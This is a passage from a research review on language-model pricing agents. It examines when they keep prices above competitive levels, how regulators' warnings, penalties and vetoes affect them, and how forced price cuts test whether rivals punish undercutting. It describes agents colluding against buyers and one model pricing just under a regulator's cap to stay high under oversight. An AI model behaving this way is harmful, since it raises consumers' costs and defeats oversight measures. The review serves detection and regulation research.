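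When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, both charged more than the Nash price. The P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent, but less than it would have against another P1 agent. Two firms earn more when both use P1 than when both use P2, but in the mixed pair the P1 agent earned less than its rival. A firm that writes its own prompt therefore faces a temptation to undercut when choosing the prompt, similar to the one it faces when setting prices. However, the comparison within mixed pairs does not establish that switching from P1 to P2 would raise the firm's profit.

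Both firms still charged more than their own Nash prices when the researchers raised the second firm's quality from 2 to 2.75. The better product sold at a higher price and earned more.

The price gap between the two endings also appears with at least one other model, but high prices are less common. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 sessions per ending. P1 produced significantly higher prices than P2, but only 76 per cent of the P1 sessions ended above the Nash price, and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. Under P2, the average price was below the Nash level. Someone who tested this model only with P2 would therefore conclude that the agents compete, although they often appear to collude under P1.

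### GPT-5.2 in two experiments

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran P1 with GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Over the last 50 rounds of 21 sessions, the average price was 1.79 (median 1.72) and the average profit was 27.2 (median 29.2). The researchers describe these averages as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels and conclude that the newer model still colludes, in their broad sense.

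The price index here is 0.70, but the profit index is only 0.43. If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 in every session, each would have earned about 32.5. Actual profits were lower because the average covers quite different sessions. In some of them, one firm must have charged much less than the other, or prices must have been so high that buyers left.

Tran and Yu ran the same model at the same effort and reached a more doubtful conclusion. Of their eight sessions, two settled at cartel-like prices and one above the monopoly price. In another, the two firms settled at different prices. Two more settled low, and prices in the last two were still falling when the session ended. In six sessions, the firms earned more than the Nash profit, but the average profit, 1.14 times the Nash level, was not significantly above it.

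| | Fish and colleagues | Tran and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 21 | 8 |
| Rounds per session | 300 | 100 |
| Rounds averaged | 251–300 | 51–100 |
| Past rounds shown to the agent | 100 | 30 |
| Agent's notes | two files, no fixed limit | at most 60 words |
| Average profit relative to Nash | 1.22 | 1.14 |

These results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The larger experiment's average of 1.22 is well within Tran and Yu's confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.41. If sessions varied as much in the larger experiment as in Tran and Yu's, 21 sessions would give an interval of about 0.15 on either side of the average. That is enough to distinguish 1.22 from 1, but not quite enough to distinguish 1.14 from 1. The difference in the number of sessions could therefore explain the whole disagreement about significance.

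With only eight sessions, a single one can also shift the average considerably. Without the overpriced pair that settled at 2.56, the average profit would be about 1.22 times the Nash profit. There is no good reason to discard that session, and the larger experiment may well include similar ones, but one overpriced market can hide profitable coordination in the others when profits are averaged.

The protocols may also matter. GPT-5.2 opened with high prices and lowered them slowly, so rounds 51 to 100 still include part of the descent. A longer session could raise or lower average profit, because a falling price increases profit while the price is above the monopoly level and reduces profit once it is below. The shorter table may also make it harder for an agent to recall what happened the last time someone cut a price. Fish and colleagues could check the first explanation without new sessions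 by computing average profits for rounds 51 to 100 of their own runs. To check the second, someone would have to run sessions with both table lengths and compare them.

### Patience, data and the number of rivals

In theory, only patient firms can sustain high prices, so an instruction about future profits should affect prices. In 12 sessions, Fish and colleagues replaced the top priority in P2 with a goal of earning profits over many periods, while recognising that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the original P2.

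The researchers present this as evidence that high prices are robust, though they would expect perfectly rational agents to respond to discounting. But the sentence doesn't specify how much more early profit is worth. A rational firm that valued each round's profit 5 per cent less than the last would have a discount factor of 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.39, and so no reason to change its behaviour. The result shows that a vague preference for early profit has little effect, but leaves open the effect of a strong one.

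Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested a stronger instruction. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and the prompt told them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter horizon. The team first confirmed that agents found the monopoly price when alone, and the Nash price in a single-round game, to within 5 per cent. Then they varied the market:

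| Market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped | 2% |
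| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A stated horizon can determine whether these agents keep prices high, so leaving it vague is risky. Keppo and colleagues also argue that diversity in horizons itself disrupts coordination, but their figures don't support this. A pair of patient agents raised prices by 22 per cent, and a pair of short-sighted agents didn't raise them at all. If each short-sighted agent lowered the price by the same amount whatever its partner, a mixed pair would raise prices by 11 per cent. The mixed pair raised them by 10 per cent.

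The team made access to data unequal by varying how much each agent could see of its competitor's past prices. This comes closer to hiding rivals' prices than anything in Fish and colleagues' pricing game, and the fall from 22 to 7 per cent suggests that seeing those prices affects how language models behave. The fall may occur because the less informed agent fails to notice price cuts, as the researchers' model assumes, or because it has less to imitate. Comparing this pair with one in which both agents lack the data would show whether the inequality matters or only the amount of information.

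The lift rises to 36 per cent with three firms, even though collusion should get harder as firms join, partly because it is measured from the Nash price, and the monopoly price rises further above that as firms are added. In the standard logit market, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the Nash price with two firms, 46 per cent with three and 54 per cent with four. If Keppo and colleagues' market behaves similarly, their lifts correspond to price indices of roughly 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Three agents would then do about as well as two, and the index would fall sharply only with four. Three agents also took noticeably longer to coordinate, so a short session could have missed their collusion.

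How an agent receives its data and reports its decision can affect prices as much as its objective does. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market with identical goods, where the Nash price is close to cost. Agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they read the raw history, including the rival's prices, and posted one price each round. Other agents read a summary of past results and returned probabilities over possible prices, from which a program drew the price for the next 25 or 50 rounds. When these agents played against copies of themselves, their prices moved towards the Nash price.

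Bichler and colleagues suggest that seeing the path of prices makes it easy for agents to represent and maintain a convention such as "we both charge the ceiling", whereas a summary leads them to look for whichever price has recently earned the most. The two set-ups differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which differences matter, and the researchers acknowledge that testing every combination isn't feasible. Whichever differences are responsible, their practical conclusion holds that an auditor who knows the model but reads only the prompt could fail to predict the price.

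### Which model sets the price

Models given the same prompt still price very differently. Lee and Park show typical price paths over 300 rounds in their three-firm market. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 settled just below it. OpenAI's GPT-5 went through a price war mid-session, then recovered to above the Nash price. Mistral 7B stayed near the Nash price, Qwen-2.5 32B fell to cost, and Llama-3.1 8B ended well below cost.

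In real markets, rival firms may buy their pricing software from different vendors. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore mixed models from four providers in markets with four firms. He used the cheapest model from each provider, with reasoning set as low as possible: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In a shortened version of P1, he told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, and gave them 20 rounds of history and two notes of up to 40 words. He ran 20 sessions of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations.

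When one model ran all four firms, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its firms charged too much, not because they competed. Their prices averaged 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and never settled. Prices in four of the 20 Gemini sessions were also too high, staying at 3.00, where every Gemini agent had opened. Haiku 4.5 came close to the monopoly outcome, as it did for Lee and Park, even though it faced one more rival and had a shorter record. This is some evidence that its high prices do not depend on one team's set-up.

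Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models, the comparison that undermines Keppo and colleagues' claim about horizons. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, which was not a significant difference. But mixing raised the index in some markets and lowered it in others. It reached 0.73 with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, compared with an average of 0.48 in those models' separate markets. With two Claude and two DeepSeek firms, it reached only 0.33, compared with 0.52. With one firm per model, it dropped to 0.02.

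Opening prices explain much of this pattern. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped adjusting and prices stayed near where they were. A market with two Gemini firms starts at a higher price and so tends to settle at a higher one. The mixing effects are tentative, however. None of the seven remained significant after Lee's main correction for multiple tests, and only the drop in the four-model market remained significant in a secondary test.

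The evidence on price stability is much firmer. Of the 100 sessions with at least one GPT firm, 11 settled on a steady price, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' and the rivals kept reacting, so prices rarely settled.

Gemini raised the market's prices but did not profit most from them. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, its firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek's firms earned a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's, much as the P2 agent out-earned its P1 partner. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time. Such infrequent responses do little to deter undercutting, so these high prices probably owe more to inertia than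 to enforcement.

### Warnings, penalties and vetoes

Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude lowers prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents in the standard market tended to collude even when their prompt told them not to, but Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini agents do respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. These findings could both be true, because an instruction can lower prices without making them competitive. An agent may also sincerely follow the instruction and still keep its price high if it thinks collusion requires firms to talk to each other.

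Garra's experiment shows such a partial effect and compares it with two other interventions. Warning DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that someone was monitoring the market did not change their profits. In a second treatment, the agents got no warning, but a regulator reduced the profit they saw. The deduction grew with the firm's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which depended on how far the average price was above the Nash level. The agents did not know the formula. In a third treatment, another seller joined the market and posted random prices centred on the old Nash price.

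| Treatment | Average price, P1 | Average price, P2 | P1 sessions above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

The warning cut the P1 agents' markup over the Nash price of 1.473 by more than half, but six of seven sessions still ended above that price. Prices under P2 rose slightly, which could easily be chance with only seven sessions. Garra notes that the difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant after the warning. But a difference of 0.13 remained, and an experiment this small would often fail to detect a real difference of that size.

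The penalty worked better, but it changed which prices were profitable. An agent that ignored its rival would also lower its price if high prices earned less. The treatment therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3.1 responds to changes in profit, which is useful to a regulator, but not whether the penalty broke up any coordination. Adding a third seller raises the same difficulty, because that alone lowers the Nash price to about 1.38. The language model agents priced below even that level, and Garra cautions that prices below the competitive benchmark may not be a sensible regulatory target.

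In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez added a regulator to a duopoly and compared logging the agents' decisions, giving an agent one chance to revise a price, and vetoing the price outright. On average, the veto reduced their index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 and the revision by 0.46, but the most effective intervention differed by model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark, while revision worked best for DeepSeek-Chat V3 and lowered its prices to below that benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the benchmark under every form of oversight and tended to price just under the regulator's cap.

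That last response shows how an intervention can supply a focal point, a price that firms settle on because it stands out. Competing agents don't need to work out a common high price if the regulator's limit already marks one. A test of a veto should therefore vary the level of the cap and check whether prices follow it. A regulator would also have to retest an intervention on each new model.

### What the designer has to record

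Because the wording matters so much, the experimenter should publish the full prompt as the model received it, including where each part appeared. In their main GPT-4 runs, Fish and colleagues put the goal in the same message as the market data. For GPT-5.2, they put it in a separate system message, which sets a model's standing instructions. That change could affect the model's behavior, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

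The record should state what the agents know about the horizon ("the long run", an unknown number of rounds or a fixed number) and give any discount factor as a number. It should also include the length of the history, any limit on the notes and whether the agents can see rivals' prices, because comparisons between teams fail over these details. Every reported price should appear with the number of rounds in the session and the rounds averaged.

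The currency unit also needs to be recorded. Garra found no significant difference between units for DeepSeek-V3.1 and used only one in his later treatments, but other models may differ. If a Gemini agent opened at 3.00 in a market where each item costs 3.20 to make, it would be selling at a loss instead of far above the monopoly price.

Finally, the experimenter should report the exact model behind every firm, its reasoning and randomness settings, and the dates of the runs. Providers can alter a model without changing its name. Lee collected his sessions in two batches on consecutive days, and the average profit index for markets of Gemini and GPT was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. One such difference among eleven combinations may be chance, but experimenters can't check for differences between batches unless they have recorded the dates.

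## Forcing a price cut to see whether the rival punishes it

Two agents that hold a high price may each be ready to punish a cut, or they may be ignoring each other. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by searching for signs of punishment in the prices that agents set on their own. They have also used forced deviations, in which the experimenter replaces one agent's price with a lower one and observes how the rival responds. Searching past prices requires no new sessions, but it is the weaker method.

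### Looking for punishment in past prices

Fish and colleagues estimated how each firm's price depended on both firms' prices in the round before:

pᵢ(t) = f + s × pᵢ(t−1) + r × pⱼ(t−1) + error

Here pᵢ is the firm's own price and pⱼ is its rival's. The constant f differs for each firm in each session, so a session with generally high prices doesn't distort the result. The coefficient s measures how sticky a firm's price is, and r measures how much it follows the rival's price. If r is 0.1, a firm lowers its price by 1 cent, on average, after its rival cuts its price by 10 cents. The researchers left out the first 100 rounds, when the agents' table of past prices was still filling up.

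| GPT-4 agents | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (s) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (r) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Fish and colleagues interpret the positive values of r as consistent with reward and punishment, and the positive values of s as a sign that punishments fade over several rounds. Both coefficients are larger under P1, the prompt ending that produced the higher prices, as one would expect if harsher punishment supported higher prices. The value of r under P2 is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

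Even the P1 coefficients describe a very mild response. Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.662 for a round. With these coefficients, the rival lowers its price by less than 3 cents in the next round and by about half as much in the round after. The resulting lost sales cost the firm that made the cut about a third of what it gained, so the cut is still profitable. Because the coefficients are averages, the rival could still respond harshly to rare, deep cuts, but the regression provides no evidence that it does.

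r can be positive even without punishment, because firms that maximise only their current profit also follow a rival's price cuts, about four times as closely as the P1 coefficient implies. Tran and Yu demonstrated this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it Fish and colleagues' prompt, but told it to maximise profit in the current round and that future profit did not count. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival, yet its r was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4 under P1. With the original long-run goal, the same model's r was only 0.07.

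At high reasoning effort and with the long-run goal, gpt-oss-20b had an r of 0.11, almost the same as GPT-4's. But when Tran and Yu forced one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent, the rival's price fell by only 0.05 per unit of the cut, which is indistinguishable from no response.

The regression can also miss punishment when the threat of it deters every price cut. Tran and Yu told two copies of Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut. Neither copy ever changed its price, so the regression could not estimate r, but both punished harshly when the researchers forced a cut.

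Agents that track a rival's price more closely don't necessarily charge higher prices either. Garra found that two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the same market usually charged similar average prices. He took this as a sign that they followed each other more closely than GPT-4 agents did, but their prices were generally lower than GPT-4's.

A more refined regression estimates responses to price cuts and price rises separately, because a firm that punishes cuts should follow them more closely than rises. Tran and Yu ran this test on firms run by GPT-5.2, which lowered their price by 0.44 for each unit a rival cut and raised it by 0.18 for each unit a rival added. The difference wasn't significant with eight sessions, and agents told to care only about the current round also tended to follow cuts more closely than rises.

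### Forced cuts between trained algorithms

The forced deviations in Tran and Yu's work originate with Calvano and colleagues, who wanted to know why their Q-learning algorithms kept prices high. Each trained algorithm is a table that lists one of 15 prices for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous round, so the researchers could look up how it would respond to a price cut that had never happened.

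Researchers let 1,000 pairs of algorithms learn until their prices settled. They then made one algorithm in each pair charge the most profitable lower price for a single round, before both returned to their learned strategies. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable.

The researchers repeated this for every possible size of cut. Among pairs that had settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78. From 1.78, the rival lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was to 1.74 or to 1.43. The algorithm that had cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit. In most cases prices returned to their starting level after five to seven rounds, and they stayed above the Nash level throughout. No pair switched permanently to low prices, which is the punishment in Friedman's argument. The researchers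 explain that experiments during learning would sooner or later have triggered such a punishment, and prices would then have stayed low until both algorithms experimented again.

After making a small price cut, the algorithm lowered its price further in the next round. Its rival's last price was still high, so the algorithm wasn't reacting to punishment. It must have learned that low prices follow a cut. Most forced deviations can't show whether firms expect punishment, only whether it comes.

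Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that algorithms need to collude. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit index fell from above 0.8 to 0.16. The coarse list of allowed prices could account for about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16. Algorithms without memory of past prices also earned little more than the coarse list would explain.

In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original Fortran program into Python and obtained the same main results: profit indices of 0.7 to 0.9 and a price war after a deviation, followed by a return to the earlier prices. A programming error in the original is therefore unlikely to explain these results. But the replication uses the same market and the same kind of algorithm, so it doesn't show how widely they hold.

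Researchers still disagree about whether the algorithms are punishing cheats. Epivent and Lambin reported in 2024 that Q-learning algorithms also start price wars when a rival raises its price. Tran and Yu found the same in their own trained pairs, where the rival lowered its price by 1.27 for each unit of a forced cut and by 1.26 for each unit of a forced rise. The algorithms seem to respond to any move away from one particular pair of prices by lowering their own. That is enough to make a price cut unprofitable, which counts as enforcement, but the algorithms may not be distinguishing cheating from other unexpected behavior.

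### Running the same market twice

Language models have no table to look up, and they choose their words partly at random. If an experimenter simply forces a cut in the middle of a session and the rival's price then falls, it might have fallen anyway. Tran and Yu therefore run the same market twice from the same moment, once with the cut and once without:

1. They save the state of the market at the end of a session, including past prices and both agents' notes.
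2. They clone the market and both agents.
3. In the clone, they replace one firm's price for one round, either with a price 10 per cent lower or with the one that would earn the most against the rival's current price. The agent still writes its usual note.
4. They let both markets continue for several rounds, usually six. Each call to a model uses the same random seed in both markets, so the agents give the same answers until one of them reads about the cut.
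5. They subtract the rival's price in the clone from its price in the original, one round after the cut, and divide by the size of the cut.

In their example, both firms charge 1.81 and the experimenter cuts one firm's price to 1.63 in the clone. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the clone and 1.81 in the original, the cut of 0.18 lowered its price by 0.18, a response of 1 per unit. If it charges 1.81 in both, the response is 0. Any drift unrelated to the cut appears in both markets and cancels out.

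Tran and Yu then compare the response with that of a firm that maximises only its current profit. Such a firm's best reply to 1.81 is 1.618 and its best reply to 1.63 is 1.541, a difference of 0.077, or 0.43 per unit of the cut. They call this ratio the best-response baseline and calculate it for each session's prices and each size of cut. It is generally between 0.29 and 0.44, but can be much lower when firms charge far more than the monopoly price. A rival counts as punishing only if it responds by significantly more than the baseline.

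Tran and Yu also require that the cut doesn't pay. They compare the deviator's discounted profit in the two markets, using a discount factor of 0.95 and counting in rounds of Nash profit. For the cut from 1.81 to 1.63, the result depends on the rival as follows, if the deviator returns to 1.81 after one round:

| Rival's response in the next round | Rival's price | Response per unit | Deviator's gain |
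|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Follows at the baseline | 1.73 | 0.43 | about 0 |
| Matches the cut | 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

At this price, a baseline response from the rival already removes the whole gain from the cut. An unprofitable cut is therefore poor evidence of punishment, and the test has to rely mainly on the size of the response. Requiring the cut to be unprofitable is still useful because it excludes rivals that respond slightly more than the baseline but not enough to deter anyone.

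Dividing the rival's response by the size of the forced cut can also mislead. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms, starting from a price of 1.78, lowered their price by 0.23 whatever the size of the cut. That is a response of nearly 6 per unit of the smallest cut in their table and about 0.7 per unit of the largest. Per-unit responses from two studies are comparable only if the forced cuts were similar in size.

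### Which agents punished

Before testing agents whose behaviour they didn't know, Tran and Yu checked that the method detects punishment by agents that do punish. Q-learning algorithms trained in the same market lowered their price by 1.30 for each unit of the forced cut, and the cut lost money. The copies of Qwen3-8B instructed to punish lowered theirs by 1.72 per unit. Their instructions imply exactly this figure, because the most profitable cut from the monopoly price is 0.263 and the punishing firm then lowers its price by 0.452 to reach the Nash price. The cut cost the deviator 2.19 rounds of Nash profit, far more than one round of punishment would. Each firm probably treated the other's punishment as a new cut, which prolonged the price war.

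The researchers then tested nine models that had no instructions to punish. Six open-weight models used Tran and Yu's own short prompt. GPT-5.2 and two gpt-oss models used Fish and colleagues' template, here with the P1 ending. The table shows what happened after a 10 per cent cut for eight of them:

| Model | Price index | Rival's response per unit | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | −0.36 |
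| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | +0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | −0.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.13 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 ± 0.11 | −0.49 |

Qwen3-8B, the ninth, also charged far more than the monopoly price. After the most profitable cut, the rival lowered its price by only 0.09 per unit, and the deviator's gain equalled 3.83 rounds of Nash profit.

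Only GPT-5.2 responded to the 10 per cent cut by clearly more than its baseline of 0.37. With OLMo-2-13B and gpt-oss-20b, the cut lost money although the rival responded weakly or not at all. This happened because prices were already fairly close to the Nash level, where a cut of this size is unprofitable even if the rival does not respond. An experimenter who checked only whether the cut was profitable would have wrongly concluded that both models punish price cuts.

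A high price index reveals little about whether agents punish price cuts. Qwen3-32B's index was 0.96, close to that of a perfect cartel. After the most profitable cut, the rival's price fell by 0.51 per unit, somewhat more than the baseline, but it fell by almost as much (0.48) when the prompt told the agents to care only about the current round. The 10 per cent cut raised the deviator's profit by almost half a round of Nash profit, so a competitor could have undercut these agents at will.

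In Tran and Yu's further checks on GPT-5.2, the agents' prices stayed lower for at least six rounds after a 10 per cent cut. This result comes from 24 forced cuts in eight sessions, however, and cuts within a session are not independent. When each session is counted as one observation, the response is still above 0.77, about twice the baseline. The response to the most profitable cut was similar on average, at 1.04, but it varied so much that it can't be distinguished from the baseline when sessions are counted this way.

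The most informative check used a session in which both firms had settled at 1.81. The researchers rebuilt it with the same prices and the same notes, which included a rule to match price cuts, and forced 10 per cent cuts again. Under the long-run goal, the rival matched the cut in full. When the agents were instructed that only the current round counted, the rival lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of the forced cut, close to the baseline of 0.43. The rule was in the notes both times, but the model applied it only when future profit mattered. This is consistent with matching to protect later profits and is evidence against simple copying of the rival's last price. However, the comparison covers only one session, with four forced cuts under the short-run goal.

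The evidence that price cuts are unprofitable against GPT-5.2 is weaker. The deviator lost 0.49 rounds of Nash profit (±0.62) after a 10 per cent cut and gained 0.36 (±0.88) after the most profitable cut. Part of the problem is that the average includes markets where the test makes little sense. In one session, both firms charged about 2.56, and a firm that cut its price by 10 per cent for one round would gain about half a round of Nash profit even if its rival matched the cut in the next. Tran and Yu afterwards selected the two sessions with cartel-like prices and tested them again. In those, the deviator lost 0.28 and 0.41 rounds of Nash profit from the cut.

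Tran and Yu compare GPT-5.2's rule to a shop's promise to match any lower price. A firm that undercuts such a shop wins customers for one round at most, so it has little reason to try. Matching is a milder punishment than the Q-learning algorithms used, but it can be enough to deter price cuts.

The one-in-nine result doesn't show that language models rarely punish, because eight of the nine are open-weight models, most of them small. The one that punished is the only commercial model tested at high reasoning effort. High effort alone doesn't explain the punishment, because gpt-oss-20b didn't punish at the same setting. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so Fish and colleagues' claim that its prices reflect reward and punishment still rests on the regression and on what the agents wrote. The Claude and Gemini models that held high prices in other teams' experiments have not been tested this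 way either.

### Three criteria in a simulated electricity market

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tested for collusion with a longer price cut and two more criteria. In their simulation, algorithms trained by reinforcement learning choose the bids of four power generators, and a grid operator buys the cheapest supply that the power lines can carry. The algorithms see the electricity price at every point in the network, but not each other's bids.

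The researchers trained the algorithms in 18 versions of the market and selected three with high prices for closer study. They required that:

- when one generator starts maximising its immediate profit, the others lower their bids, reduce its profit and later return to their earlier bids;
- algorithms with a short memory and little concern for the future bid more competitively;
- a generator that deviates gains at first, but ends up worse off if all of them go on to maximise their immediate profit in turn.

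The researchers judged that two markets, both with low demand, met the criteria. In the third, prices were also above the competitive level, but the other generators did not punish a deviation, and the deviator kept its gain. The researchers attribute those prices to market power. When a power line is full, a generator behind it can charge more because nobody else can supply its customers, whatever the other generators do.

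The result for short-sighted algorithms is less clear than the verdict suggests. Their bids were not consistently lower, so the criterion failed as originally stated. When the researchers repeated the forced deviation with these algorithms, the punishment disappeared in both low-demand markets. This is evidence that the punishment depended on memory or concern for the future, but it also means that market power explains at least part of the high prices there. Because the researchers removed memory and concern for the future together, they can't tell whether the algorithms no longer had a reason to punish or just couldn't remember the deviation. Tran and Yu's version of this control avoids that problem because their short-sighted GPT-5.2 agents kept the full price history and notes.

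Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also judge punishment by how bids change over time, without calculating how far a generator would lower its bid for its own immediate benefit. But their test has a clear advantage over Tran and Yu's because the deviation continues for many rounds.

### What a single forced cut can miss

A strategy that punishes only a second or third low price would pass Tran and Yu's test as harmless. Such a strategy is reasonable for an agent that has been told to explore, because it may treat a single low price as an experiment. The test could also miss a strategy that ignores cuts of 10 per cent and responds only to much deeper ones. Calvano and colleagues tried every size of cut and also forced cuts that lasted five rounds. Doing this with language models would multiply the cost, since each test already takes about as many calls as the session before it, and Tran and Yu spent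 $109 on GPT-5.2 alone. It would be cheaper to force a few long, deep cuts in the sessions where a shallow one drew no response.

The test can also miss weak punishment. For the open-weight models, it could reliably detect only responses that exceeded the baseline by at least 0.10 to 0.32 per unit, depending on the model. It is very unlikely to have missed a rival fully matching the price cut.

Running the market twice works best if the same random seed produces the same answer. Tran and Yu checked this in their trading market by cloning it without forcing anything. With a model on their own server, the two copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. With a model on OpenAI's servers, they agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent, because the company doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer. The differences averaged out to about zero, so they add noise to the results but don't bias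 them. An experimenter who uses a commercial model therefore needs more forced cuts for the same precision.

Pricing agents that firms already use are harder to test because an outsider usually can't copy them along with their history and notes. Tran and Yu suggest testing such an agent in a replica of its market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing them with similar markets without forced cuts. A replica would need the agent's actual notes. GPT-5.2's rule for matching price cuts was in notes it had written during the session, so a fresh copy of the model might not have that rule.

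## Ruling out high prices that nobody enforces

Only one of the nine models in Tran and Yu's forced-cut tests punished a price cut, yet several of the others charged near or above the monopoly price. Something other than enforcement must have kept those prices up. At least five causes are possible, and each requires a different check.

| Why prices may be high | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent takes its price from a number in the prompt | Multiply all prices and costs by ten, or add an irrelevant price |
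| The agent follows a rule that ignores its rival | Remove the rival, or tell the agent that only the current round counts |
| The agent fears punishment but would never punish | Force a price cut |
| A learning algorithm never found out what pays | Correct its estimates for untried prices, or search for the best way to exploit it |
| Both firms get the same advice from the same model | Give one firm a different model |

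### Multiplying every price by ten

In the logit market, multiplying a, a₀, μ and c by ten only changes the currency. A unit then costs 10 to make, the Nash price is 14.73 and the monopoly price is 19.25. Any punishment that was enough to deter a price cut before the change is still enough after it, so the price index should stay the same whether the agents compete or collude. If the index moves, the agents are probably choosing numbers that look reasonable to them.

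Tran and Yu ran this test on their prompted agents. Two copies of Qwen3-8B had an index of 1.86 in the standard market, which corresponds to a price of about 2.31 for a product that costs 1. With all prices multiplied by ten, the index was 0.98, which would have looked like an almost perfect cartel to a researcher who ran only that version. The last column below comes from sessions in which the researchers told the agents that only the current round's profit counted.

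| Price index | Standard | Prices × 10 | Only current round counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 ± 0.32 | 0.98 ± 0.31 | 2.16 ± 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 ± 0.49 | 1.87 ± 0.56 | 2.16 ± 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.90 ± 0.18 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 ± 0.32 | −0.09 ± 0.13 | 0.60 ± 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.27 | 0.69 ± 0.19 |
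| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 ± 0.30 | −0.19 ± 0.19 | −0.54 ± 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 ± 0.72 | not run | 0.01 ± 0.02 |

Changing the currency moved the index for every model tested this way except Qwen3-4B. This movement is good evidence that those models were following a rule about numbers. Qwen3-4B's stable index is only weak evidence of a strategy, because an agent can ignore its rival and still pass the test. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost has an index of 0.06 in the standard market and −0.94 after the currency change, so the test detects it. An agent that always charges twice its cost also ignores its rival, but it passes because its index is 1.17 in both currencies.

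Fish and colleagues ran seven sessions at each of three price scales for each prompt ending, so their records allow the same check on GPT-4, though with so few sessions it would detect only a large shift.

Researchers can also test for anchoring directly by adding an irrelevant number to the prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, and its median price fell from 8.60 to 1.55. In 51 per cent of sessions with the line, the model opened at exactly 1.34, before it had seen any rival's price. Fish and colleagues' template already contains such a number, the price that no customer would exceed. Tran and Yu's version varies this ceiling at random between sessions, from 1.5 to 2.5 times the monopoly price, so researchers can check whether prices follow it.

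The trading game has its own version of the currency test. If the random orders of uninformed traders become four times as large, the equilibrium orders of the informed traders do too, whether they compete or collude. Two copies of Qwen3-8B barely reacted to such changes. For each unit of the asset's value, they ordered 0.80, 0.91 and 0.93 when the random orders had a standard deviation s of 0.5, 1 and 2. For two traders who always order b per unit of value, the collusion index (0 at the Nash order, 1 at the cartel order) is

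4 × (1 − √2 × b/s)

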